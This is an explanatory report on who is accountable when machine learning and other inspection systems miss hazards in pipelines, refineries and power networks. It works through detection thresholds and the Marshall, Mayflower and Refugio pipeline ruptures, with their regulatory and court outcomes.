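# Accountability when machine learning inspection misses a hazard in refineries, pipelines, power lines and chemical plants

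## What inspection and monitoring systems do, and what counts as a miss

Process safety is the work of preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at refineries, chemical plants, oil and gas pipelines and other sites that hold hazardous materials. Ordinary workplace safety deals mostly with falls, cuts and other injuries to one person at a time. Process accidents are much rarer, but one can kill many workers and harm people who live nearby. Power lines hold nothing toxic, but a worn hook that drops a live cable into dry grass can start a wildfire. Power line and pipeline companies therefore have much the same task of finding small defects in a very large network before they do harm.

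Engineers do not rely on any single safeguard for that task. They combine several, called barriers, such as a steel wall with extra thickness, inspections that catch the wall thinning, an alarm in the control room and an automatic shutdown. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) explain in *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* that failures will occur however well a company designs its plant, and that independent barriers must then keep them from growing into accidents. The risk-management company DNV carried out the study for Norway's offshore safety regulator. Inspection is an unusual barrier because it only produces information, which makes nobody safer until someone repairs the pipe, lowers the pressure or stops the process.

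The operator, the company that runs the plant, pipeline or power network, used to get that information from human inspectors and from alarms with fixed limits. Some of it now comes from learned systems, which are software trained on data instead of programmed with hand-written rules. Markussen and colleagues expected such software to spread quickly through the petroleum sector, first as a source of advice, but in 2024 they still described its offshore use as at an early stage.

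### From raw data to a decision

Operators use machine learning in three main ways, and in each the software does only one step of a longer job.

The most familiar use of machine learning in inspection is reading images and signals. The data may be drone photographs of a pylon, X-rays of a weld, ultrasonic echoes, or readings from an in-line inspection, in which the flow carries a measuring instrument through a pipeline. The software divides the data into small pieces and scores each by how much it resembles a defect. An analyst looks at the high-scoring pieces, discards some and estimates the size of the suspected defects in the rest. An engineer then calculates whether the equipment can still hold its load, and the operator decides whether to repair it now or later, reduce the pressure or shut down.

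Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions*, describe the same sequence in factories, where a camera feeds a decision station and the decision station feeds quality control. Their review covers manufactured goods, and a pipeline company cannot scrap a doubtful pipe the way a factory can scrap a doubtful part, but the technical difficulties are the same. Defects vary in size, position and texture, and harmless surface marks can look like damage. In supervised learning, people label examples as sound or defective and the model learns to reproduce the labels, so much also depends on who does the labeling. In one case from the review, a skilled worker marked flaws by hand in scans of 3D-printed metal parts, and the trained classifier reached an accuracy above 80%. A model trained this way will tend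 to learn the worker's skill but also miss the kinds of flaws the worker overlooks.

Anomaly detection, the second use, means flagging readings that depart from a model of normal operation. A refinery has sensors for temperature, pressure, flow and level all over the site. The software learns from months of ordinary running how these readings move together, and raises a flag when new readings differ too much from what it expects. Control-room staff have to work out what the flag means and whether to adjust the process or stop it, sometimes within minutes. The method suits the industry because it needs no examples of accidents. Markussen and colleagues note that companies often have plenty of data on normal running but little on faults or accidents, the states they most want to detect. However, the software treats whatever occurred during the training period as normal, including any slow leaks.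 Markussen and colleagues also warn that it is not guaranteed to raise an alarm in a situation outside its training.

Predictive maintenance means estimating from data when equipment will fail, so that a crew can repair it first. In the offshore drilling example that Markussen and colleagues work through, sensors record vibration, temperature and pressure, and the algorithm also learns from old maintenance reports and past breakdowns. It produces a forecast or a proposed schedule, which a planner uses to bring work forward or put it off. A forecast that is too optimistic can lead the planner to cancel the visit that would have exposed the error. Markussen and colleagues include among their main examples of risk that necessary maintenance may be left undone when software sets longer intervals than before. They add that companies may cite continuous monitoring as a reason to test equipment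 less often, so that dangerous faults stay hidden for longer.

Most of these tools only advise. Advisory and planning software has few established standards, according to Markussen and colleagues. An automatic shutdown, by contrast, is a safety function, an action that people rely on to prevent or limit an accident. It must meet strict engineering standards, which also govern how much credit a company may claim for independent safety layers. But a wrong answer from an advisory tool can also leave a cracked pipe in service.

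### Thresholds, and what 90% means

A model usually outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system raises a flag. A real hazard that the system does not flag is a miss, or false negative. The probability of detection is the chance that an inspection flags a flaw of a given type and size, so a figure for deep cracks is of little use for shallow ones. A trustworthy figure comes from blind tests on pieces whose flaws the testers know and the inspectors do not. A false call is a flag where there is no hazard, and the false-call rate is the share of sound locations that the system flags.

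Suppose an operator inspects 10,000 locations, of which 20 have real flaws of the same type and size. The system has a probability of detection of 0.90 and a false-call rate of 2%. It finds 0.90 × 20 = 18 flaws and misses 2. It also flags 2% of the 9,980 sound locations, or about 200. Now suppose that lowering the threshold raises the probability of detection to 0.95 and the false-call rate to 5%.

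| | Higher threshold (0.90 and 2%) | Lower threshold (0.95 and 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found, of 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Flaws missed | 2 | 1 |
| False calls | about 200 | about 500 |
| Share of flags that are real flaws | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| Share of passed locations that are sound | 99.98% | 99.99% |

The bottom row is the most likely to mislead. A vendor, the company that supplies the inspection service, instrument or software, could truthfully advertise that 99.98% of the locations its system passes are sound, even though the system misses one flaw in ten. The figure is so high because flaws are rare, and 99.8% of the locations were sound before any inspection. A system that never raised a flag would therefore be 99.8% accurate, while the useful system in the left-hand column is only about 98% accurate because of its false calls.

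Lowering the threshold finds one more flaw but adds about 300 false calls. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the follow-up each flag requires. If an analyst spends five minutes on a photograph, 300 false calls take 25 hours, which is trivial compared with a burst pipe. If each flag means digging up a buried pipeline, the operator faces 300 extra excavations for one flaw, and each excavation carries some risk.

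There is no agreement on how many misses are tolerable. Chang Lin (常琳), a researcher on the safety of mining equipment, proposed in 2025 that video analysis systems in Chinese mines should miss at most 10% of what they are meant to detect and keep false alarms to 5% or less. Applied to the 10,000 locations, those limits would permit 2 missed flaws and about 500 false calls, the worse figure from each column. The comparison is only rough, because analysing mine video is a different task from looking for cracks. Markussen and colleagues explain that Norwegian rules require companies to have criteria for acceptable risk but do not fix the limits, which the operator typically sets.

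False calls also wear people out, and tired people miss things. In September 2022 a release of naphtha, a flammable petroleum liquid, caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and killed two employees. According to Chemistry World, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that more than 3,700 alarms had gone off in the 12 hours beforehand, about one every 12 seconds, which overwhelmed the control-room staff and delayed their response to critical alarms. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) lists "alarm flood" on its cover as one of four safety issues. Many of those alarms were probably correct, and the finding concerns alarms in general, not learned systems. Still, a threshold low enough to catch every flaw could also overwhelm the people who check the flags. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of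 Process Safety*, advises companies to keep reviewers' workloads manageable and give them the evidence behind each flag, so that they do not simply defer to the machine.

### Four ways to miss a flaw

After an accident people tend to say that the inspection "missed" the flaw. The word can hide four quite different failures.

Some misses happen because nobody examined the flaw. A drone may have skipped a tower, an instrument may have been unable to pass a tight bend in a pipe, or a planner may have postponed the visit. Better analysis software would not prevent these misses, because it would have no data to analyze.

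Sometimes an instrument passes over a flaw, but the data does not show it, and even an expert with unlimited time would not find it there. An ultrasonic beam reflects well from a crack that faces it but poorly from one that lies edge-on. A photograph may be blurred, or the damage may be on the side of a bracket that faces away from the camera.

In other cases the data contained evidence of the hazard, but the software did not flag it. The score fell just under the threshold, or the flaw was unlike anything in the training set. Conditions may also have changed since training because of new equipment or operating procedures, a problem that Markussen and colleagues call model deterioration. Of the four failures, only this failure to flag available evidence belongs to the learned system alone.

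Sometimes the system or the inspector correctly flags a hazard and nobody acts. The clearest recent example is a chemical tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, which failed in May 2026 and killed 11 people. *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (Rush, 2026) reported that a contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service" ten months earlier.

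The chance that a flaw is repaired is the chance that someone examines it, times the probability of detection, times the chance that someone acts on the flag. If an inspection reaches 95% of the same 20 flaws and detects 90% of those it reaches, and the operator acts on 90% of the correct flags, then 19 flaws are inspected, about 17 are flagged and about 15 are repaired. Nearly five flaws stay in service, yet the vendor can truthfully quote a probability of detection of 0.90. If the vendor measured that figure only on images in which an expert could see the flaw, it also leaves out flaws that don't show up in the images, and fewer flaws would be repaired than this calculation gives.

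Different people also control different steps. The operator decides what to inspect and what to do about a flag. The instrument limits what the data can show, and the vendor trains the model and often proposes the threshold. A miss blamed on the AI may turn out to be a problem with the maintenance budget.

### Who can be asked to answer

Besides the operator and the vendor, four parties recur in these cases. An inspection contractor, which may also be the vendor, sends people and instruments to the site and signs the report. A certifier checks a product or procedure against a published standard. A regulator enforces legal duties. An insurer agrees in advance to pay for certain losses and may require inspections as a condition of cover.

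One accident can implicate many organisations, as an explosion at a steel plant in Baotou, in northern China, shows. On January 18, 2026, a pressurised spherical tank burst there, killing 10 people and injuring 84. According to the official inquiry, summarised in Yicai's *包钢板材厂爆炸事故调查报告公布* (2026), corrosion and fluctuating loads had cracked the inner wall over a long period until the crack went right through and hot water began to leak beside a weld. Nobody took effective action, and the tank tore apart about an hour and a half later. The investigators faulted the plant and its parent companies, two supplier firms, the local branch of the state inspection institute, the regulators and the local government, and held 62 people responsible. Prosecutors approved the arrest of seven plant staff, and the authorities penalised four organisations, including the inspection institute.

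Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome to a regulator, a court or the public. Liability is a legal obligation to pay damages or a penalty for it. A single accident often raises both, as did the August 2025 blast that killed two workers at US Steel's Clairton Coke Works in Pennsylvania. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces US workplace safety law, imposed liability by issuing 10 citations and fining the company $118,214, according to *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast* (Raby, 2026). The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent agency that investigates root causes but does not regulate or issue fines, provided accountability by publishing an account of what went wrong and recommending new procedures to US Steel and its cleaning contractor. Accountability and liability can also fall on different parties. An insurer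 may have to pay for an accident it played no part in, while a vendor whose software failed may owe nothing under its contract but still have to explain the failure.

Machine learning makes it easier for each company to blame another, since three different companies may be responsible for the training data, the threshold and the decision to act. Shah sensibly advises naming an accountable owner before a pilot begins, but that does not settle who pays for a missed hazard.

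### What the accident record shows

Searches of accident records, mostly American and Chinese, found no official investigation that blamed a major accident on a hazard missed by a machine learning inspection system, but such a case may still exist.

The causes that investigators have published recently are of an older kind. gHale's *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (2026) reports that the CSB attributed a June 2025 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, which did $95 million of damage, to valves opened by mistake. At Clairton, the CSB found that workers had flushed valves with pressurised water for at least three years without a written procedure. The CSB's *Incident Reports Volume 4* (2026) includes a fire at an Eastman plant that the company traced to fatigue cracking at a weld, the kind of flaw that inspection software does look for.

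The absence of a case could mean that learned systems do the job well, but there are other possible explanations. The systems may be too new, or too far from the critical decisions, to have had much chance to fail badly. Investigations are also slow. The CSB took about a year over Clairton, 15 months over Monaca and 21 over Toledo, so a miss in 2026 might not surface until 2028. A software miss also leaves little trace, because a cracked weld that the model passed looks the same in the log as a sound one. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the original data and the version of the model that read it, and an operator may have kept neither.

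The best available evidence therefore comes from accidents with earlier tools: instruments whose signals human analysts classified, alarm software that followed fixed rules, and gauges that stuck. This evidence applies to machine learning by analogy, and the analogy is strong for accidents where people mishandled a warning but weaker for those where a person or software misread the data.

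## The Marshall pipeline rupture of 2010: a misclassified crack and alarms explained away

An ultrasonic instrument recorded the crack in the oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, five years before the pipe ruptured, and leak-detection software raised an alarm within five minutes of the rupture. People misread both signals. No machine learning system was involved, but companies could use one to classify crack signals and judge alarms.

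Line 6B, a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge, carried crude oil from Indiana across Michigan to Ontario. It burst in a wetland at 5:58 p.m. on July 25, 2010, and Enbridge did not find out for more than 17 hours. About 843,000 gallons escaped, and much of the oil reached the Kalamazoo River. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil. The main record of the accident is *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents.

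### What the 2005 inspection recorded

Line 6B was built in 1969. Its steel wall was a quarter of an inch thick, and the builders had wrapped the pipe in plastic tape to keep water off the metal. In places the tape came loose, moisture got underneath and the steel corroded. Small cracks started in the corrosion pits and slowly joined up.

In 2005 Enbridge hired PII Pipeline Solutions to look for cracks with an in-line inspection. PII's instrument sent sound into the pipe wall at an angle. A crack reflected some of the sound back, and the strength of the echo gave an estimate of the crack's depth. PII designed the instrument to find cracks more than 1.18 inches long and about 0.04 inch deep, and it detected the ones at Marshall. On the 40-foot length of pipe that later burst, PII reported six features, including one 51.6 inches long where the pipe would fail.

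PII's analysts also had to classify each feature. They used "crack-like" for a single straight crack and "crack-field" for a cluster of small ones, the usual sign of stress corrosion cracking, in which corrosion and tension together split the metal. A junior analyst labelled all six features crack-field. A supervisor changed them to crack-like during the final quality check, and Enbridge received the report with those labels.

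After the rupture, PII re-examined the raw signals and concluded that the junior analyst had been right. The change of label mattered because Enbridge used a different rule for each type of defect to decide what to dig up.

| The 51.6-inch feature | As reported in 2005: crack-like | As PII reanalysed it: crack-field |
|---|---|---|
| Description | One crack, 51.6 inches long | A cluster whose longest crack was 3.5 inches |
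| Estimated depth | 0.063 inch (22% of the wall) | 0.091 inch (32% of the wall) |
| Enbridge's rule for digging | Calculated failure pressure below 796 psi, or depth over 40% | Longest crack over 2.5 inches, or depth of 25–40% |
| Outcome under the rule | No excavation | Excavation |

The failure pressure is the internal pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi), at which engineers expect a damaged pipe to burst. Enbridge's cut-off of 796 psi was the pressure the pipe had survived in a water test when it was new. For the 51.6-inch feature, the calculation gave a figure somewhere between 796 and 867 psi, comfortably above the 624 psi that was the line's maximum operating pressure, so Enbridge left the pipe in the ground. Under the crack-field label there would have been no need for the calculation, since the 3.5-inch crack alone was long enough to require a dig. Enbridge had in fact excavated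 every reported crack field that met the length rule. (The greater depth in the right-hand column comes from a method that PII developed only in 2008, so nobody could have used it in 2005.)

The pipe burst at no more than 486 psi. Some of the gap between that and the calculated figure reflects five more years of growth, which left the crack 84% of the way through the wall. But the calculation also contained errors. Enbridge assumed a wall 0.285 inch thick, a number from the crack instrument that PII did not intend as an accurate local measurement, when the nominal thickness was 0.25 inch. It also ignored the instrument's sizing tolerance and the corrosion that another inspection had found at the same spot in 2004. The NTSB reran the assessment with Enbridge's own software and found that correcting any one of these errors would have put the feature on the list for excavation.

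Enbridge's choice of threshold was also enough to make it miss the crack. The company excavated corrosion if the calculated failure pressure was below 1.39 times the maximum operating pressure, but excavated cracks only if it was below the water-test pressure, about 1.28 times the maximum. Cracks should have had the higher threshold, because Enbridge itself considered crack measurements less reliable than corrosion measurements. Of 929 crack-like features on the line, 29 fell below the crack threshold and 61 below the corrosion threshold. The Marshall feature was among the extra 32, a small number of excavations for a 293-mile pipeline.

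Enbridge had a chance to correct the mistake in 2007, when another of its pipelines ruptured near Glenavon, Saskatchewan, after an inspection had underestimated a crack. The company changed how it assessed cracks on that line but never applied the new method to the 2005 data from Line 6B.

### Seventeen hours in the control room

Enbridge ran Line 6B from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. Its leak-detection software, the Material Balance System, compared the expected flow between two points with the metered flow and raised an alarm when too much oil was missing. The "5-minute" alarm was meant to detect the largest leaks and the "2-hour" alarm the smallest.

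The software's calculations assume a pipe full of liquid, so they were known to be unreliable when the pipe contained a bubble of vapor. Such a bubble, which engineers call column separation, forms when the pressure falls so low that some of the oil turns to vapor. Staff usually dealt with it by pumping in more oil until the pipe was full. A large leak also empties part of the pipe and can look the same on the screen, but pumping in more oil then makes the spill worse.

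Line 6B burst three minutes after staff began stopping the pumps for a planned ten-hour shutdown. Pressure alarms appeared at once on the screen of the controller, who was running Line 6B and three other pipelines, and a 5-minute leak alarm followed. At 6:05 p.m. the analyst responsible for the leak software told the controller that the cause was column separation. The controller was reassured when the alarm cleared minutes later, but it had cleared only because the oil had stopped flowing. The pressure at the Marshall pumping station stayed at zero all night.

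At about 8 p.m., a new shift took over. Enbridge did not require a written handover, and the new shift lead later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the leak alarm. In Marshall, a resident phoned 911 at 9:25 p.m. to report a very strong smell of gas or crude oil. Firefighters searched with instruments that detect combustible gas, found nothing and left before 11 p.m.

At 4:04 a.m. the night controller restarted the line. The first 5-minute leak alarm came eight minutes later, and a second analyst again blamed column separation. Enbridge's procedure was to shut down if staff could not clear a column separation within ten minutes. The shift lead instead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the pipe, and pumping continued for about an hour. By then oil was entering at roughly 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons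 since the restart. The controller told a colleague at the terminal that either the line had drained badly during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking".

The shift lead, the analyst and an on-call supervisor discussed the problem by phone at 6:35 a.m. The analyst said the alarm was false because the software could not be trusted during column separation, and the supervisor told them to try again. The controller said "Something about this feels wrong" at the end of the second restart, which ran from 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. and set off many more alarms.

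The next controller looked back through the pressure data, saw the sudden drop at the time of the shutdown and raised it with the shift lead. At 10:16 a.m. a second shift lead asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager advised against it because nobody had phoned in, adding, "if it's a rupture someone's going to notice that". The manager also agreed to a third restart. At 11:17 a.m. a gas company worker called to say there was oil in the creek, and staff closed the valves on either side of the break within minutes.

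Enbridge restarted the line twice, pumping oil into the broken pipe for about an hour and a half in total. The NTSB estimated that the restarts accounted for 683,436 gallons, or 81% of the spill. If Enbridge had read the first evening's alarms correctly, it could have kept the spill to about 160,000 gallons.

Staff had a plausible reason to think of column separation first. One analyst told investigators that it accounted for three in five alarm calls on a typical shift, and few of the staff had ever seen a rupture. Enbridge trained controllers on simulated leaks, but the simulator did not include the leak software's alarms. The frequency across the whole network was a poor guide to this pipeline, though, and nobody first checked the terrain or the alarm history. Line 6B had produced only three column separation alarms in the previous year, none near Marshall, and the ground there is fairly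 flat, while column separation is most common around hills.

The explanation was also nearly impossible to disprove from the control room. Once the analyst had settled on column separation, staff blamed every further alarm on unreliable software. They gave the analyst's opinion more weight than the zero pressure at the station, which did not depend on the leak software. They even took the lack of phone calls from Marshall as a sign that there was no leak. Canada's pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board, likewise concluded that Enbridge had repeatedly misinterpreted the alarms and not followed approved procedures.

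It had also become unclear who was responsible for the decision. Under the written procedures, the controller decided whether to stop the line, and the analyst's flowchart did not contain the words "valid" and "false". In practice, everyone waited for the analyst to call the alarm valid or false. The night analyst later told investigators that it was the controller's job to work out from the pressures whether there was a leak.

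Enbridge staff had made a similar mistake in 1991, when they took a rupture in Minnesota for column separation and instrument error and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company introduced the ten-minute rule because of that accident. One controller told investigators that by 2010 staff were used to exceeding it.

### Who answered for the spill

The NTSB named corrosion fatigue cracks as the probable cause of the rupture and blamed "pervasive organizational failures" at Enbridge for the rupture and the long release. These failures included poor management of known cracks, poor training of control-room staff and too little public education about pipelines. The NTSB also criticised the federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), for weak rules on cracks and weak oversight. In 2012, a PHMSA director told investigators that the agency expected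 companies to excavate all cracks, but its rules did not clearly say so.

The investigators blamed PII much less. They found that it had mischaracterised the cracks and that Enbridge had therefore not evaluated them as crack fields. They thought Enbridge would likely have dug up the 51.6-inch feature if it had been labelled correctly. But the statement of probable cause does not mention PII, and none of the recommendations went to it. The investigators reasoned that misclassification is a normal risk of in-line inspection and that Enbridge should not have relied on a single technology without allowing for mistakes.

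That seems mostly fair, since Enbridge chose the thresholds and did the faulty calculations. It is a little generous to the vendor, though, because an operator cannot easily allow for a weakness that the vendor has not disclosed. PII acknowledged that corrosion affects how deep a crack appears, and that it had neither put this in its brochures nor explicitly told Enbridge.

On July 2, 2012, eight days before the safety board adopted its report, PHMSA proposed a civil penalty of about $3.7 million for 24 violations. Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB* described the fine as a record. Fourteen of the violations were for failing to stop the line or follow control-room procedures. Only four concerned the management of cracks and other defects, although a misjudged crack had made the rupture possible. Public criticism also focused on the control room. Michigan Public's *Enbridge employees compared to 'Keystone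 Cops' in 2010 Kalamazoo River oil spill* (2012) reported that Debbie Hersman, who chaired the safety board, compared the control-room staff to the Keystone Cops, the bungling policemen of silent films.

The larger penalties came in a July 2016 settlement with the US government, which also covered a smaller Enbridge spill at Romeoville, Illinois. According to the Department of Justice's *United States, Enbridge Reach $177 Million Settlement After 2010 Oil Spills*, Enbridge agreed to pay $62 million in civil penalties and spend at least $110 million to prevent spills. Matheny (2016) reported in the Detroit Free Press that the remaining $5 million went towards the government's costs, on top of about $58 million that Enbridge had already repaid.

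Marshall accounted for $61 million of the penalties. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Enbridge Clean Water Act Settlement* puts the spill at 20,082 barrels or more, so the penalty was about $3,040 a barrel. Some members of the public objected that this was too little to deter so large a company, according to the agency's *Response to Public Comments* (2017). The cleanup cost was probably the stronger deterrent. Courthouse News reported that Enbridge had spent more than $1 billion on required cleanup for the two spills, on top of the settlement.

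PII was not a party to any of this. Every defendant in EPA's *Consent Decree* (2017) is an Enbridge company. The government sued under the Clean Water Act and the Oil Pollution Act, which put liability on whoever owns or operates the facility the oil came from, not on an inspection contractor that mislabels a crack. Any claim Enbridge had against PII would have been a private contract matter. A federal statute also bars the use of the safety board's accident reports in civil suits for damages, so the most detailed public account of PII's mistake could not have been evidence in such a suit.

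### Where a learned classifier would have acted

In 2005 PII used algorithms to select and size the signals, and human analysts then classified them by type. Software can now learn to classify them too. For each suspicious spot, an ultrasonic inspection produces something close to a picture, with distance along the pipe on one axis, position around the pipe on the other, and brightness showing the strength of the echo. A neural network trained on many such pictures, each labelled with its type, scores a new picture for every type, and the software usually reports the type with the highest score. A second network may estimate the depth.

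In the Marshall case, this software would have done the work of the junior analyst and the supervisor. It would not have changed Enbridge's assumed wall thickness, its handling of corrosion or its lower safety margin for cracks. It could still have prevented the rupture, because a correct crack-field label would have led to an excavation regardless of the result of the later calculation.

Whether the software would have chosen the correct label depends on where its training labels came from. A network trained on the labels in PII's finished reports would have learned to repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Labels from excavated pipe are much better, and *Crack Detection and Management* (2022) describes how companies already combine in-line inspection with direct examination of the pipe in the ditch. But crews dig mostly where the rules require it. Of the 929 features that PII called crack-like,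 900 were above the pressure cut-off, so few of those labels would have been checked by excavation. An error like labelling a crack field as a single crack, with a failure pressure above the cut-off, would therefore be missing from both the training data and the test data.

Operators should be careful with error rates that come only from excavations of flagged features, because these don't show how often dangerous features are classified as harmless, as one was at Marshall. To measure that, someone has to dig up a random sample of the features the classifier considered harmless, or cut out sections of pipe and examine them in a laboratory. After the accident, Enbridge began excavating enough features to check its inspection results statistically.

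The crack at Marshall was detected but misclassified, so even a perfect probability of detection would have made no difference. The relevant rate is the probability of identification, which is the chance that a detected feature is assigned the right type. In a recommendation to the industry's research council, the NTSB (2012) asked for a review of inspection tools that covered both probabilities. If each is 90%, an inspection finds and correctly labels only 81% of flaws.

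A learned classifier improves on the 2005 process if the vendor passes on its scores. Suppose the network gives the 51.6-inch feature a 60% chance of being a single crack and a 40% chance of being a crack field. If the vendor reports only the more likely type, Enbridge receives the same wrong answer as before. If Enbridge sees both numbers, it can apply the stricter rule whenever a crack field is a serious possibility, and at worst it excavates the pipe unnecessarily. PII had equivalent information in 2005, when two of its analysts disagreed, but the final label did not show their disagreement.

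Software could also take over the analyst's job in the control room. The American Petroleum Institute's guidance on leak detection, as quoted by the NTSB, already described automatic evaluation of an alarm's cause as desirable. A system trained on Enbridge's alarm records would have had many examples of column separation and hardly any of ruptures, labeled with the staff's own explanations. It would probably have produced the same explanation as the analysts on the night of the rupture, unless its designers had also given it data on the terrain around Marshall and the alarm history of that line.

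## The Mayflower and Refugio ruptures: how a court and a jury judged missed flaws

Enbridge's inspection report listed the dangerous crack at Marshall under the wrong label. Inspection data gave even less warning before two later US ruptures. In March 2013 an ExxonMobil pipeline split near Mayflower, Arkansas, at a point where an inspection shortly before had shown no defect. In May 2015 a Plains All American pipeline burst near Refugio State Beach, California, where corrosion was almost twice as deep as the latest inspection had indicated. A federal appeals court threw out five of the nine charges against ExxonMobil, but a California jury convicted Plains of a felony.

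### Mayflower: a seam that passed every review

The Pegasus pipeline carried crude oil 859 miles from Illinois to Texas. Some of its pipe was made before 1970, when manufacturers often welded pipe seams with low-frequency electric current. These seams are more likely to fail than others. The federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, concluded that a manufacturing defect in one of these seams caused the spill of several thousand barrels.

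The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, heard ExxonMobil's challenge to the penalty. Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod's opinion, *ExxonMobil Pipeline Company v. United States Department of Transportation* (2017), set out the rules then in force. An operator needed a written integrity management program if its pipeline could affect a town, a sensitive habitat or a shipping route. It had to inspect at five-year intervals, deal with the problems it found and decide which segments to inspect first. When setting that order, an operator "must consider" a list of risk factors, including earlier inspection results, seam type and leak history.

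If old seam-welded pipe was "susceptible to longitudinal seam failure", the operator also had to choose an inspection method that could check the seam. The rules did not explain how to tell which pipe was susceptible, but the Baker Report, guidance that PHMSA had commissioned and published in 2004, contained a decision tree for this. When a seam broke in service or in a high-pressure water test, the operator was to find out why. If the cause was fatigue from repeated pressure changes, or corrosion concentrated along the seam, the pipe was susceptible.

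Several of the pipeline's seams failed in water tests in 1969 and 1991, and eleven more failed in a test in 2005–2006. An outside metallurgist found neither fatigue nor seam corrosion in the eleven. ExxonMobil blamed mill defects and cold during the test, which had made the steel brittle. It replaced the broken pipe and classed the line as not susceptible to seam failure. It reached the same conclusion in 2007, 2009 and 2011.

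In 2012–2013 the company nevertheless ran an in-line tool designed to find seam defects and cracks. The vendor was still processing the data when the pipe split. Even after the accident, knowing that a seam had failed, the vendor could not identify a defect at the point of rupture. Better analysis software would probably not have helped, unless the signal contained a pattern the vendor's analysts missed.

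### Process or result

PHMSA charged ExxonMobil with nine violations and imposed a penalty of $2,630,400. The central charge, on which four others depended, was that ExxonMobil had not properly considered the risk of seam failure, even though eleven broken seams "strongly suggested" that the pipe was susceptible to it.

The court struck out all five. It read "consider" as requiring operators to "carefully undergo an informed decision-making process in good faith", not to reach the right answer. ExxonMobil had followed the decision tree and hired one of the Baker Report's authors to help apply it. PHMSA had put the same report into its enforcement manual. Elrod reasoned that if a rupture were enough to prove a violation, every operator with a leaking seam would be liable, and Congress had not authorized that.

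PHMSA's best argument was that brittle pipe can break without first developing fatigue cracks, so the absence of fatigue might be a symptom of the weakness and not a sign of safety. If so, the decision tree could not detect the hazard that mattered most on this pipeline. The court answered that all pipe of this type is prone to brittleness and that the tree presumably allowed for it. That is a weak answer to an engineering objection because it presumes the tree accounted for brittleness without showing that it did. The legal answer is stronger. If PHMSA thought the tree was unsound, it should have warned operators before penalizing one for using it. One sentence in the Baker Report classed any segment with a seam failure as susceptible, but the judges found the guidance contradictory and gave ExxonMobil the benefit of the doubt.

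Judge James Graves agreed with the other judges that ExxonMobil had lacked fair notice, but he thought the word "consider" was ambiguous and would have deferred to PHMSA's reading of it. The majority held that the rule plainly required only a process, and pointed out that PHMSA could write a rule based on results, for example by declaring every old seam-welded pipe susceptible.

The court did uphold a violation on a smaller point, because ExxonMobil had not followed its own written program. The company's risk software had a field for whether a crack-detection tool had been run successfully on the line. In 2011 ExxonMobil entered yes because it expected to run one soon. The run slipped by about two years, and the company never corrected the entry.

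PHMSA had set the penalty for the false entry at $783,300, partly because it considered the entry a cause of the accident. The court disagreed and told PHMSA to reconsider the amount. The tool did not show the flaw when it finally ran, so running it on time would not have prevented the spill. PHMSA suggested that the tool might have been the wrong one, but had made no formal finding on that. This reasoning has the awkward consequence that the worse an inspection tool is, the less harm an operator appears to do by failing to use it. Faegre Drinker, ExxonMobil's law firm, put the cancelled part of the penalty at $1.8 million in *ExxonMobil Pipeline Company Wins Precedent-Setting Appeal of PHMSA Final Order in Fifth* (2017).

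### Refugio: 47% reported, 89% measured

Plains's Line 901 carried heated crude oil 10.7 miles along the California coast. Foam insulation covered the coated steel, and plastic tape around the foam was meant to keep water out. Water got in anyway, and the steel rusted under the foam, which blocked the electric current that normally protects buried pipe. On May 19, 2015, the pipe burst at about 56% of its maximum operating pressure. PHMSA's *Failure Investigation Report* (2016), the main technical record, puts the spill at 2,934 barrels, or about 123,000 gallons. Prosecutors later put it at more than 140,000 gallons.

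Plains had hired Rosen, a well-regarded inspection company, to survey the line in 2007, 2012 and 2015, the last time 13 days before the rupture. Rosen used magnetic flux leakage, in which magnets on the tool saturate the pipe wall with a magnetic field. Where metal is missing, some of the field leaks out and sensors record it. Software then draws a box around each signal and calculates the length, width and depth of the missing metal. Vendors calibrate these calculations by pulling a tool through test pipe that contains defects of known size. PHMSA does not describe the software as machine learning, but, as with a learned system, its accuracy depends on how closely the real defects resemble the ones used for calibration.

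At Refugio, rust about half an inch thick clung to the steel, and part of it was magnetite, which is magnetic. The rust could carry some of the tool's magnetic field that would otherwise have leaked out, making the corrosion look shallower than it was. PHMSA's outside consultant thought that the rust and the complex shape of the corrosion were partly to blame for the tool's error, but did not estimate how much of it they explained. The tool's speed and magnetic field were within the normal range.

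| Source of the figure | Depth at the rupture point, share of wall thickness | Excavated defects whose reported depth was within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 survey | 19% | 33% |
| 2012 survey | 45% | 58% |
| 2015 survey | 47% | 57% |
| Laboratory, after the rupture | 89% | |

Early press coverage gave different numbers. Oil & Gas Journal's *PHMSA finds 82% WT loss at Santa Barbara rupture site* (2015) reported that the pipe had lost 82% of its wall thickness, compared with 45% in the inspection. Those figures came from a preliminary order that the final investigation superseded.

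Plains' instructions also made the corroded patch look smaller. The company had told Rosen to merge neighboring boxes into a single defect only if they were at least 15% deep, although companies typically merge all of them. Rosen reported a patch of about 5.4 by 5.5 inches, but the real one measured 12.1 by 7.4 inches. A longer patch weakens the pipe more.

### What a tolerance of ±10% promises

Rosen specified that its depth figures would be within 10 percentage points of the true depth 80% of the time. A reported depth of 47% meant a true depth between 37% and 57%, with 80% certainty. On a wall 0.344 inch thick, that is 0.127 to 0.196 inch of missing metal, but the laboratory measured 0.318 inch.

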